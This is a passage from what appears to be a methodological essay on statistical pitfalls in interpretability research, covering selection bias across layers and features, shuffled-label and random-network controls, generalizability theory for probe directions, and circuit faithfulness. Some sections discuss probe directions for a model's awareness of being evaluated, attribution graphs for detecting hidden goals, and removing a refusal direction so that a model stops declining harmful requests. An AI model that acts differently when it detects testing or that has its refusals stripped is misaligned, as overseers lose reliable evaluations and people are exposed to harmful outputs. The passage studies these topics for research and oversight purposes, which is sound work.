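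Agreement among items can make a test worse even when all of them measure the right thing. The psychologist Jane Loevinger described such cases in 1954 and called the effect the *attenuation paradox*. In classical test theory, greater consistency should help, because a test's correlation with an outside criterion equals the correlation of its error-free scores with that criterion times the square root of the test's reliability.

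An idealised test has 20 yes-or-no items, each of which half the population passes. A person passes an item if their trait plus some random noise for that item is above average. The trait and the noise follow bell curves. The table gives computed results for this test as the noise falls.

| Correlation of each signal with the trait | Reliability of the total score | Correlation of the total score with the trait |
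|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last row, everyone above average passes all 20 items and everyone below fails all 20. The test is perfectly consistent, but it shows only which half a person is in. With noisier items, someone slightly above average passes perhaps 12 and someone far above passes 18, so the total carries more information. The paradox depends on the items being equally difficult. If each item had a different difficulty, 20 noiseless items would sort people into 21 levels of ability.

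The paradox supports Cronbach and Meehl's warning about high internal consistency. If all the fraud pairs contrast blatant intent with no intent, the most consistent direction may separate those pairs perfectly but give little help in ranking the requests in between.

### The best of many scores

How much the fraud team gains by picking the best of 32 layers depends on the size of its test. Suppose the direction is worthless at every layer. Treating the 40 fraud sentences and 40 honest ones as independent, the AUROC at a single layer averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

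$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}} = \sqrt{\frac{81}{12 \times 40 \times 40}} \approx 0.065$$

The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer would therefore score, on average, $0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.065 \approx 0.63$. The chance that at least one layer passes a 5% significance test is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores aren't independent and picking the best layer inflates the score less. If every two layers' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the expected best score would fall to 0.56. Using more test items reduces the inflation even more. With 4,000 pairs and independent layers, the expected best score would be 0.513.

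Searching through features gives many more chances of finding a high score by luck, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have tens of thousands of them. If 73,728 features had independent chance scores on the same 80 sentences, the expected best AUROC would be about 0.78. Real SAE features are inactive on most text, which limits how many could score well by chance on a given set. Still, if a search turns up a "fraud feature" with an AUROC of 0.78 on such a small set, the score may be due to chance.

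Selection does little harm when the true differences are large compared with the random variation in the scores. If layer 19 truly scores 0.95 and no other layer exceeds 0.70, layer 19 will nearly always win and its published score will be about right. The usual safeguard is to divide the data into three parts, one to build the directions, one to choose among them, and one to score the winner. This leaves less data for each step. A team with 40 held-out pairs would have to choose on 20 and test on 20, which makes both steps noisier.

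### Sending chance through the same search

When data are scarce, researchers can measure the effect of the search by repeating it on data with randomized labels. The fraud team could swap the two labels in a random half of its pairs, rebuild the direction at all 32 layers, and record the best score. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of best scores expected by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the procedure. If $B$ is the number of chance runs, $T_{\text{obs}}$ the real result and $T^{(b)}$ the result of chance run $b$, the estimated p-value is

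$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real result as one more draw, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of runs $B$. The number of runs only limits how small the p-value can get. The minimum is about 0.048 for 20 runs and 0.0099 for 100.

A shuffled-label test has to repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer, on every shuffle. An AUROC of 0.634 would arise by chance about 2% of the time at a layer chosen in advance, but 46% of the time as the best of 32 independent layers. A team that found its best layer first and shuffled the labels only at that layer would report 2% instead of 46%.

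Shuffling the labels tests whether the scores are related to the labels at all. It can't show that the relation involves fraud, because shuffling would also remove a relation that came from bluntness. A *control task* tests how well the probe can learn arbitrary answers. Researchers give each word a random but fixed label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on, say, parts of speech, much of its accuracy comes from memorising words.

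*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) used shuffling to check a common way of reading meaning from a model's word embeddings, the vectors it starts with. The researchers trained predictors to map each word's embedding to a list of properties that people had named for the word. On one list, the predictors scored 0.25 on a scale that combines precision and recall, close to a ceiling of 0.27. They still scored 0.10 with shuffled properties, but only 0.01 with dense random values. The real score is two and a half times the shuffled one, although the paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones. Up to two fifths of the real score may come from the structure of the list, but shuffling doesn't account for the rest.

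In another control, which is more troubling for the method, they replaced only the words' categories with random ones, so that a dog might become a kind of tool. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. A high total score is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings contain categories. The result doesn't show that the embeddings lack them, because the other properties stayed intact.

### Random networks

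The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. They tested many regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found small regions whose activity was significantly related to the pictures.

A language model with random weights can serve as a control. It has the same architecture as the trained model but has learned nothing, so a method's success on it can't come from learned computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports using this control with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 sentences to tell positive from negative film reviews, both for BERT and for 100 randomly reinitialised copies of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model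 did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so the result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

A probe can succeed on a random network because different words enter the network as different vectors, and some of the differences survive the random layers. The probe can then learn that "dreadful" tends to occur in negative reviews, without relying on anything the network learned. When the same study tested probes for parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available in the input.

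The result of the comparison depends on which parts of the model the researchers randomise. To test a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of named places, they kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to 38% after the random layers, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model's result was far outside the range for randomised layers. This supports the claim that the trained layers add spatial information, but most of what a probe finds in them was already in the embeddings.

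If a random network did as well as the trained one, we could still use the fraud alarm, but we would have strong reason to doubt that the model has learned to represent fraud.

### SAEs against random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built similar controls for SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three versions that restrict either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds each feature's direction. In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the *frozen decoder* version, the directions stay random, and training can adjust the encoder. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

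The table gives their results for one SAE design with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces. For probing, they trained a classifier on the single feature whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples of a concept. Guessing would score 0.50. For editing, they altered features to change one fact about a subject (such as the country Paris is in) without changing others (such as the language its people speak).

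| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing column shows the effect of searching many features for the best match. In the frozen encoder, chance determines which text each feature responds to, yet the best feature for each concept still reached 0.64. Its advantage over guessing was about three fifths of the fully trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by accident.

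This kind of match may persist in a fresh sample, because activations contain information about many concepts and a random combination of their entries can be truly related to one of them. The feature would then be a usable detector, but its success would not show whether the SAE had discovered a unit of the model's computation. To detect this problem, researchers need to compare the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size, searched in the same way.

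The summary figures in this study are themselves somewhat selective. It reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 for the frozen decoder against 0.72) and editing (0.73 for the soft-frozen decoder against 0.72), but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across 30 comparisons in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality.

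The soft-frozen version also isn't purely random, since both its encoder and its directions can learn. The results support Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that good scores on these measures don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. The evidence for meaningful features is better when an SAE clearly beats the restricted versions.

Some choices also cannot be settled with new data or a random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a toy system in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, as does one containing only B. A researcher who publishes one of them has picked between equally good explanations. Testing more inputs will not reveal this, but an intervention will. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the system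 outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0.

### Success rates and existence proofs

Published case studies rarely report how many attempts failed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by the AI company Anthropic, is an exception. It uses *attribution graphs*, each of which maps the steps from one prompt to one output. To draw a graph, the researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a more readable substitute, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, and trace how the substitute's features affect one another. They then group related features by hand.

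The model outputs "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model output "Sacramento".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper calls its published cases a biased sample and adds that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers tried prompts that interested them, so the rate for ordinary requests could be higher or lower.

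Suppose a mechanism appears in 90% of the prompts with a satisfying graph (an invented number). If those prompts are a quarter of all that the researchers tried, and nothing is known about the rest, the mechanism could appear in anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5% of all the prompts. A similar doubt applies to one of the study's best-known results, that the model chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. They suggest that their tool may have missed the features in the other poems, or that the model doesn't always plan.

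The researchers offer their cases as existence proofs, evidence that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts. This is a good answer to the objection that they selected their examples, because the claim that a model sometimes plans a rhyme needs only one sound example, however many other poems they discarded.

The example must still be sound, and a long search makes that harder to ensure. If researchers examine 1,000 candidates and none is real, about 50 will pass a check with a 5% false-positive rate. A second, independent check with the same rate would leave two or three. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to run validation experiments only after settling on a case. Not all of these experiments are independent checks, because the way the interventions work guarantees that some of the effects measured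 inside the model will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

An existence proof also can't support claims about frequency. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. Their selected cases show that it can do so, but showing that it does so routinely would require counting how often it happens across prompts that they hadn't chosen for having clear graphs.

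Component names often imply a claim of this kind. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined an attention head in Pythia-160M that an earlier circuit study had called a "previous-token head". On 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is enough for an existence proof, since the head does sometimes behave as its name suggests, but a reader who sees only the name will expect it to do so most of the time.

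Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence than finding one. An attribution graph that reveals a hidden goal is important no matter how many other graphs were unreadable. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no hidden goal should only modestly lower the suspicion that a model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that their method missed the problem.

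## Whether a concept direction survives a change of wording

Suppose all 400 of the fraud team's sentences begin with "Help me". Testing new pairs in the same form would show whether the chosen layer had scored well only by luck, but not whether requests phrased as emails or questions would give the same direction and score. Educational testers address this problem with *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the thing measured and how much from choices the tester could have made differently.

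### Facets and variance components

The *object of measurement* is what the scores are meant to distinguish, such as the pupils in a school test. In many studies of concept directions it is the model, because researchers use the scores to compare models. A *facet* is a set of similar measurement conditions, such as all acceptable templates or all acceptable item sets. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, points out that the investigator decides which conditions are acceptable, so two researchers may define the same facet differently. A design is *crossed* if it combines every condition of one facet with every condition of the others.

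Say the team builds a fraud direction in three models, using three templates for each, and gets these AUROCs in percentage points (all numbers in this example are invented):

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 64 | 65 | 68 |
| Model B | 73 | 74 | 75 | 74 |
| Model C | 83 | 84 | 73 | 80 |
| Average | 77 | 74 | 71 | 74 |

Model A beats model B on template 1 and loses to it on the other two. This is an *interaction* between model and template. The team can estimate its size by hand:

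1. If there were no interaction, each score would equal its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For model A on template 1, that is 68 + 77 − 74 = 71. The actual score is 75, which leaves +4.
2. The nine leftovers are three 4s, three −4s and three 0s. Their squares add up to 96. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives an interaction variance of 24.
3. The models' averages (68, 74 and 80) have a variance of 36. Each average covers three templates, so the interaction accounts for 24/3 = 8 of this. The other 28 is variance between the models.

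These quantities are *variance components*. Because the team used only one item set, both still include effects of the items. Suppose further item sets let it split the 28 into 24 for the model and 4 for the interaction of model and item set, and split the 24 into 20 for the interaction of model and template and 4 for everything else. The *generalizability coefficient* for an average over $k$ templates and $n$ item sets is then

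$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{kn}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{mt}$ and $\sigma^2_{mi}$ are the variances from the interactions of model with template and model with item set, and $\sigma^2_{res}$ is the remaining variance. $E\rho^2$ approximates the expected squared correlation between the models' observed averages and the averages they would get over all acceptable templates and item sets.

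With one template and one item set, the coefficient is 24/52 = 0.46. Using four item sets raises it to 24/(24 + 20 + 1 + 1) = 0.52, while four templates raise it to 24/(24 + 5 + 4 + 1) = 0.71. With a single template, the coefficient can't exceed 24/44 = 0.55, no matter how many items are used.

A template that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the models' ranking, so the formula leaves it out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI benchmarks, illustrates this with a simulation in which changing the prompt changes the difficulty of the questions. On a long, fixed benchmark, these changes largely cancel out when comparing models. Researchers who report a model's score itself, such as 0.74, have to count these shared shifts as error. A second coefficient, $\Phi$, counts them, so it is usually lower.

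### Treating one template as the only possible one

A researcher can also declare a facet *fixed*, which means that any repetition of the study would use the same conditions. Brennan's invented example is a writing test with three essay prompts and two raters. The coefficient is 0.74 if other prompts would have been just as acceptable, and 0.88 if the test will always use these three. The pupils' scores are the same in both cases, but the coefficient is higher with fixed prompts because a pupil's knack for one of them counts as part of what the test measures. The researcher then can't draw conclusions about other prompts.

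In the fraud example, fixing a single template raises the coefficient from 0.46 to (24 + 20)/52 = 0.85. This is the right figure if the company will only ever score requests in that template, but it doesn't support a claim about fraud in general.

The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), where he criticised experiments that tested a few words, treated them as fixed in the statistics, and drew conclusions about language. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, explain it with two possible titles for the same brain-imaging paper. The first is that a region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second is that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The standard analysis supports only the first title, though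 most researchers would prefer the second.

The fallacy can have large effects. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which there was no effect. Tests that allowed for variation between people only, or between words only, could produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several sets of brain scans and found that in most of them, ignoring variation between stimuli had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%.

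Adding participants makes the problem worse, because it makes the result more precise for the same few stimuli. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, the proper analysis shrank the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. *The generalizability crisis* argues more broadly that psychology researchers routinely treat people as a sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites.

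A study that builds its concept direction from thousands of items in one template has sampled only one template, so it can't estimate how much the choice of template affects its results.

### Thirty-six templates for one concept

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) used a crossed design to test directions for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build such a direction as the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Two earlier studies used the resulting scores to test whether larger models are more aware. *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open-weights large language models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models, while *Representational depth of evaluation awareness shifts with scale in open-weight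 language models* (Manek, 2026) found a negative correlation across 11.

Noël wrote six texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe deployment, then paired every evaluation text with every deployment text to make 36 templates. The task text was byte-for-byte identical throughout. Noël then tested how well each template's direction separated 400 other prompts already labelled as testing or deployment. As in the earlier studies, the score was the AUROC's greatest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

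The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across templates, and was positive for 21 templates and negative for 15. Three templates pair the same evaluation text, which tells the model human supervisors are watching, with different second texts. When the second text was about an agent partway through a live job, the correlation was +0.94, and scores rose from 0.170 in the smallest model to 0.217 in the largest. When it was about a private everyday chat, the correlation was −0.82, and scores fell from 0.242 to 0.188. When it was about a production service, the correlation was −0.02.

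With only four models, a strong correlation can easily arise by luck. Noël therefore split the 400 scoring items into random halves 20 times and computed each template's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of items in each half, so the slopes don't depend much on which items were used. But all the slopes came from the same four models, so this check can't show whether other models would give similar ones.

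The directions themselves also changed with the template. Across ten models from four families, two directions built from the same template on separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different templates had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Random directions in the same space would have a similarity near zero, so directions from different templates still overlap in part. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all templates, while 40% is specific to the evaluation text and 32% to the deployment text.

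For a template, the direction computed from a single task text had a similarity of 0.99 to the direction from the full set, partly because the design varies only the framing between the two sides. In Manek's published prompts, which vary in wording from item to item, a direction from one item had a similarity of only 0.14 to the full direction.

### Why more items can't fix the comparison

In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The generalizability coefficient for a single template and a single item sample was 0.018. The interaction of model and template was 13.4 times as large as the interaction of model and items, so with one template, even unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021. Unlimited templates with the study's four blocks of items would raise it to 0.541. The remaining error would then come from the items, so adding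 more of them would help.

The number of templates a study needs depends on how much the models really differ. Noël calculates that about nine templates would be enough to reach the usual target of 0.80 for the coefficient if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102, but the same models' scores span only 0.023 when averaged over all 36 templates. When the analysis treats the evaluation and deployment texts as separate facets, a study needs 56 evaluation texts. The separation matters because the 36 templates contain only twelve independent texts, and treating them as 36 independent draws raises the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

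Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families. The table uses the same conventions for all three, so the Qwen2.5 coefficient is 0.012 instead of 0.018.

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Templates with a positive correlation | Variance belonging to the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
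| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In every family, the template can reverse the sign, and the interaction of model and template accounts for a larger share than the model alone. The magnitudes differ widely, however, and Noël acknowledges that they rest on very few models and that the 0.8% shouldn't be applied to other families. In OLMo-2, larger models score higher under five of six templates, so the trend is less arbitrary than in Qwen2.5.

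Noël also designed the texts instead of sampling them from what researchers write, and a more varied set will produce a larger template component. Noël answers the objection that the set is unusually diverse by noting that both published correlations fall inside the range it produces. This is weak support, since a range from −0.99 to +0.94 includes nearly every possible correlation. A better defence is that the texts are ordinary descriptions of a test or a deployment, and the published method doesn't exclude any of them.

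### Software settings and directions without content

Differences in the analysis software accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than the wording of the prompts or any other component. Noël wrote 12 versions of the software, all consistent with the published description of the method. They differed in which layers they searched, whether they dropped blank tokens before averaging, whether they truncated long prompts, and how they marked the ends of lines. At one point in the project, the line-end setting alone reversed the sign of a main result.

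The two classes in the 400 scoring prompts also differ in format. Those labelled as testing are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "write" distinguished the classes. A direction can therefore score well on this set by tracking the format of the prompts.

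Noël rebuilt the direction after randomly swapping the labels within Manek's published pairs of prompts. Such directions carry no consistent information about evaluation, but across four models and two prompt layouts, their average score was 70% to 116% of the published score, exceeding it in two of the eight cases. No model's original direction beat its permuted directions by at least two standard deviations under both layouts. One did so under only the first layout, and two did so under only the second. Manek's released code contains both layouts and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers.

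The same weakness appears with refusal, where word counts separate harmful from harmless instructions in a standard set, again with an AUROC of 0.993. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, only three directions clearly beat their permuted versions.

### Which published claims held up

Noël's reanalysis supports the correlation with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported. Searching many layers for the best score inflates that score, but when Noël subtracted the inflation expected by chance, the correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël couldn't run the permuted-label test, which would have required the original prompts and new runs on 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The correlation has therefore survived one correction for one template, and it is still unknown whether a different template would change its sign.

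Manek's main claim, that the layer with the highest score shifts as models grow, did not hold up. The scores are almost equal across many layers, so small changes in the items move the peak far. When Noël resampled the items, the peak moved across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. The shift might be real, but this method can't detect it. Manek's score for the largest Qwen2.5 model, 0.190, was also below the average for permuted directions under both layouts.

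Noël attributes the disagreement between the two studies to wording. The experiment shows that wording can produce both signs, but not that it caused this disagreement. The studies had only the Gemma and Llama families in common and used different generations of each, so the difference in models could also have contributed.

### Different wordings or different meanings

A direction that changes with the template isn't necessarily faulty. "You are chatting privately with an ordinary person" and "You are an agent partway through a job" describe different situations, and a good representation should distinguish them. Subtracting each prompt's representation from that of the same evaluation text should therefore give different directions. A similarity of 0.37 between them could show that the model represents the two situations correctly.

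Noël's design can't settle this because it has one text for each situation, so wording and meaning change together. A study could separate them by using several paraphrases of each text. If paraphrases of the private-chat text gave nearly identical directions, while the private-chat and agent texts did not, the objection would be right about the directions. That still wouldn't justify the comparison of models. A score that depends on which kind of deployment the researcher had in mind measures a narrower contrast than "evaluation awareness" and should have a narrower name.

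Adding an instruction to a prompt can change a model's truth direction much more than rewording that instruction does. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Some prompts contained only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In others, the researchers first asked whether the statement was correct, which gave the model a different task. For simple facts, the directions from the two conditions were almost orthogonal. When the researchers reworded the question, the directions stayed closely aligned.

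The change in direction was also larger than the loss in accuracy. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to prompts with the instruction, accuracy on simple facts dropped sharply only at some layers. Two nearly perpendicular directions can both rank true statements above false ones if true and false statements differ along both directions. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that a probe will fail on the new wording.

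In the same study, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 of their main model, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, so they ranked false statements above true ones. The failure disappeared in the middle layers. Negation changes what a sentence means, but that doesn't excuse the failure, because the probes were supposed to track truth and the Paris sentence is true. If researchers state in advance which changes should not affect a score, they can't explain away a failure like this afterwards.

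For refusal, the answer depends on how the direction is used. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline, including harmful, incomplete and impossible ones. Directions from different kinds of request typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Adding any of them to the activations had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal. The directions differed more clearly in their effects when they were removed. Without the safety direction, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined 30% to 50% of those that were incomplete, impossible or based on treating the model as a person.

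Some researchers check whether a shared template could explain their result. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety in six models, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. At every layer, the two kinds of refusal prompt resembled each other less than their matched controls did. The paper concludes that a shared template isn't why the refusals look alike. But the check doesn't vary the wording, so it can't show whether the direction would survive a rewrite.

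Changing the text a probe reads can alter the conclusion about one concept but not another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the sentiment probe originally read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering experiments used the first 24 words followed by a fixed ending. One direction built from the longer texts steered the models 76% to 100% as strongly as the plain difference of means. When the researchers built the directions from the short prompt, the figure fell to 22% to 54%. A similar change for truthfulness did not change the main pattern.

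Research on *persona vectors*, directions for character traits such as "dramatic", already uses several templates. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts for each of 240 traits, one prompt encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) combines each of five fixed templates with each of twelve questions.

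Averaging over five templates helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose that persona vectors resembled Noël's directions, with 27% of the variance common to all templates and the other 73% specific to each one. Two directions that each averaged five separate templates would then have an expected similarity of about

$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.73/5} \approx 0.65$$

compared with 0.27 for two single templates with no text in common. Nobody has shown that persona vectors do behave this way, and *PERSONA* (2026) gives some reason to expect better. Its researchers had several different language models write the contrasting prompts, and the resulting vectors all worked well for steering the personality of one target model, LLaMA-3-8B. This is good evidence that the steering method doesn't depend on one author's phrasing. As the refusal directions show, though, vectors can have similar effects on behaviour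 while pointing in quite different directions, and a test on one target model can't show whether a change of template would alter the ranking of several.

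## Whether a circuit found on one template explains the task

A circuit is supposed to show how a model carries out a task. Researchers usually find one using prompts built from a few templates, then name it after the task, as in "the circuit for subject-verb agreement". That name covers every sentence where a verb must agree with its subject. If the model uses different components for sentences with other structures, the name is too broad.

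### How researchers find and score a circuit

Circuit discovery starts from pairs of prompts that call for different answers. For subject-verb agreement, the *clean* prompt might be "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and the *corrupted* prompt "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. The researchers choose a measure $M$ of the output, such as the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs. The model's behaviour on the pair is the difference

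$$Q = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})$$

They then score the edges between the model's components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. To find out how much an edge matters, they can patch its activation from the corrupted prompt into the clean run and see how far $M$ falls. Doing this for every edge and item is slow, so most studies estimate the effect from gradients. A widely used method, EAP-IG, moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ small steps. If $a_k$ is an activation on the edge at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with it, the activation's score is

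$$\frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

and the edge's score is the sum over its activations. The researchers average each edge's score over all items and keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. These edges form the circuit.

To test a circuit, researchers run the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit patched. *Faithfulness* is the circuit's behaviour divided by the full model's, $Q_{\text{circuit}}/Q_{\text{model}}$, where $Q$ is the change in the metric $M$ from its value on the corrupted prompt. Suppose $M$ is −0.6 on the corrupted prompt and +0.6 on the clean one, and the circuit alone brings it to +0.48 (invented numbers). Faithfulness is then 1.08/1.2 = 0.9. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that researchers generally aim for at least 0.8.

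### How averaging hides two circuits

Suppose the fraud team looks for the circuit behind the model's refusals. Half of its test prompts are direct requests and half are emails. Only three edges affect refusal, their effects are additive, and the full model scores 10 on the refusal measure for every prompt. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Edge | Score on direct requests | Score on emails | Average |
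|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the team keeps two edges, it picks A and B, and the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on both kinds of request. Only one of these edges has an effect on any given request, even though the circuit looks like one mechanism with two parts. Separate searches would have found A and C for direct requests and B and C for emails. Each of those circuits has a faithfulness of 1.0 on its own template and 0.1 on the other.

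An uneven mix of prompts can hide the second circuit altogether. If 95% of the items are direct requests, the averages are 8.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 1 for C, so the team keeps A and C. The average faithfulness is 0.955, even though the circuit recovers only a tenth of the behaviour on emails.

Rai and colleagues produced the first effect in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using addition problems and an *entity binding* task, in which the model recalls which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. High faithfulness on a mixed dataset is therefore no evidence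 that the model uses a single mechanism.

They then looked for the same problem within tasks by writing 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and comparing 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 when tested on the first object and 0.27 when tested on the eighth.

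### Resampling, rephrasing and single items

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance. *Resampling variance* is how much the circuit changes when researchers draw new items from the same distribution. *Rephrasing variance* is how much it changes when they reword the prompts. *Sample-wise variance* is the spread in faithfulness from one item to another. They compare circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

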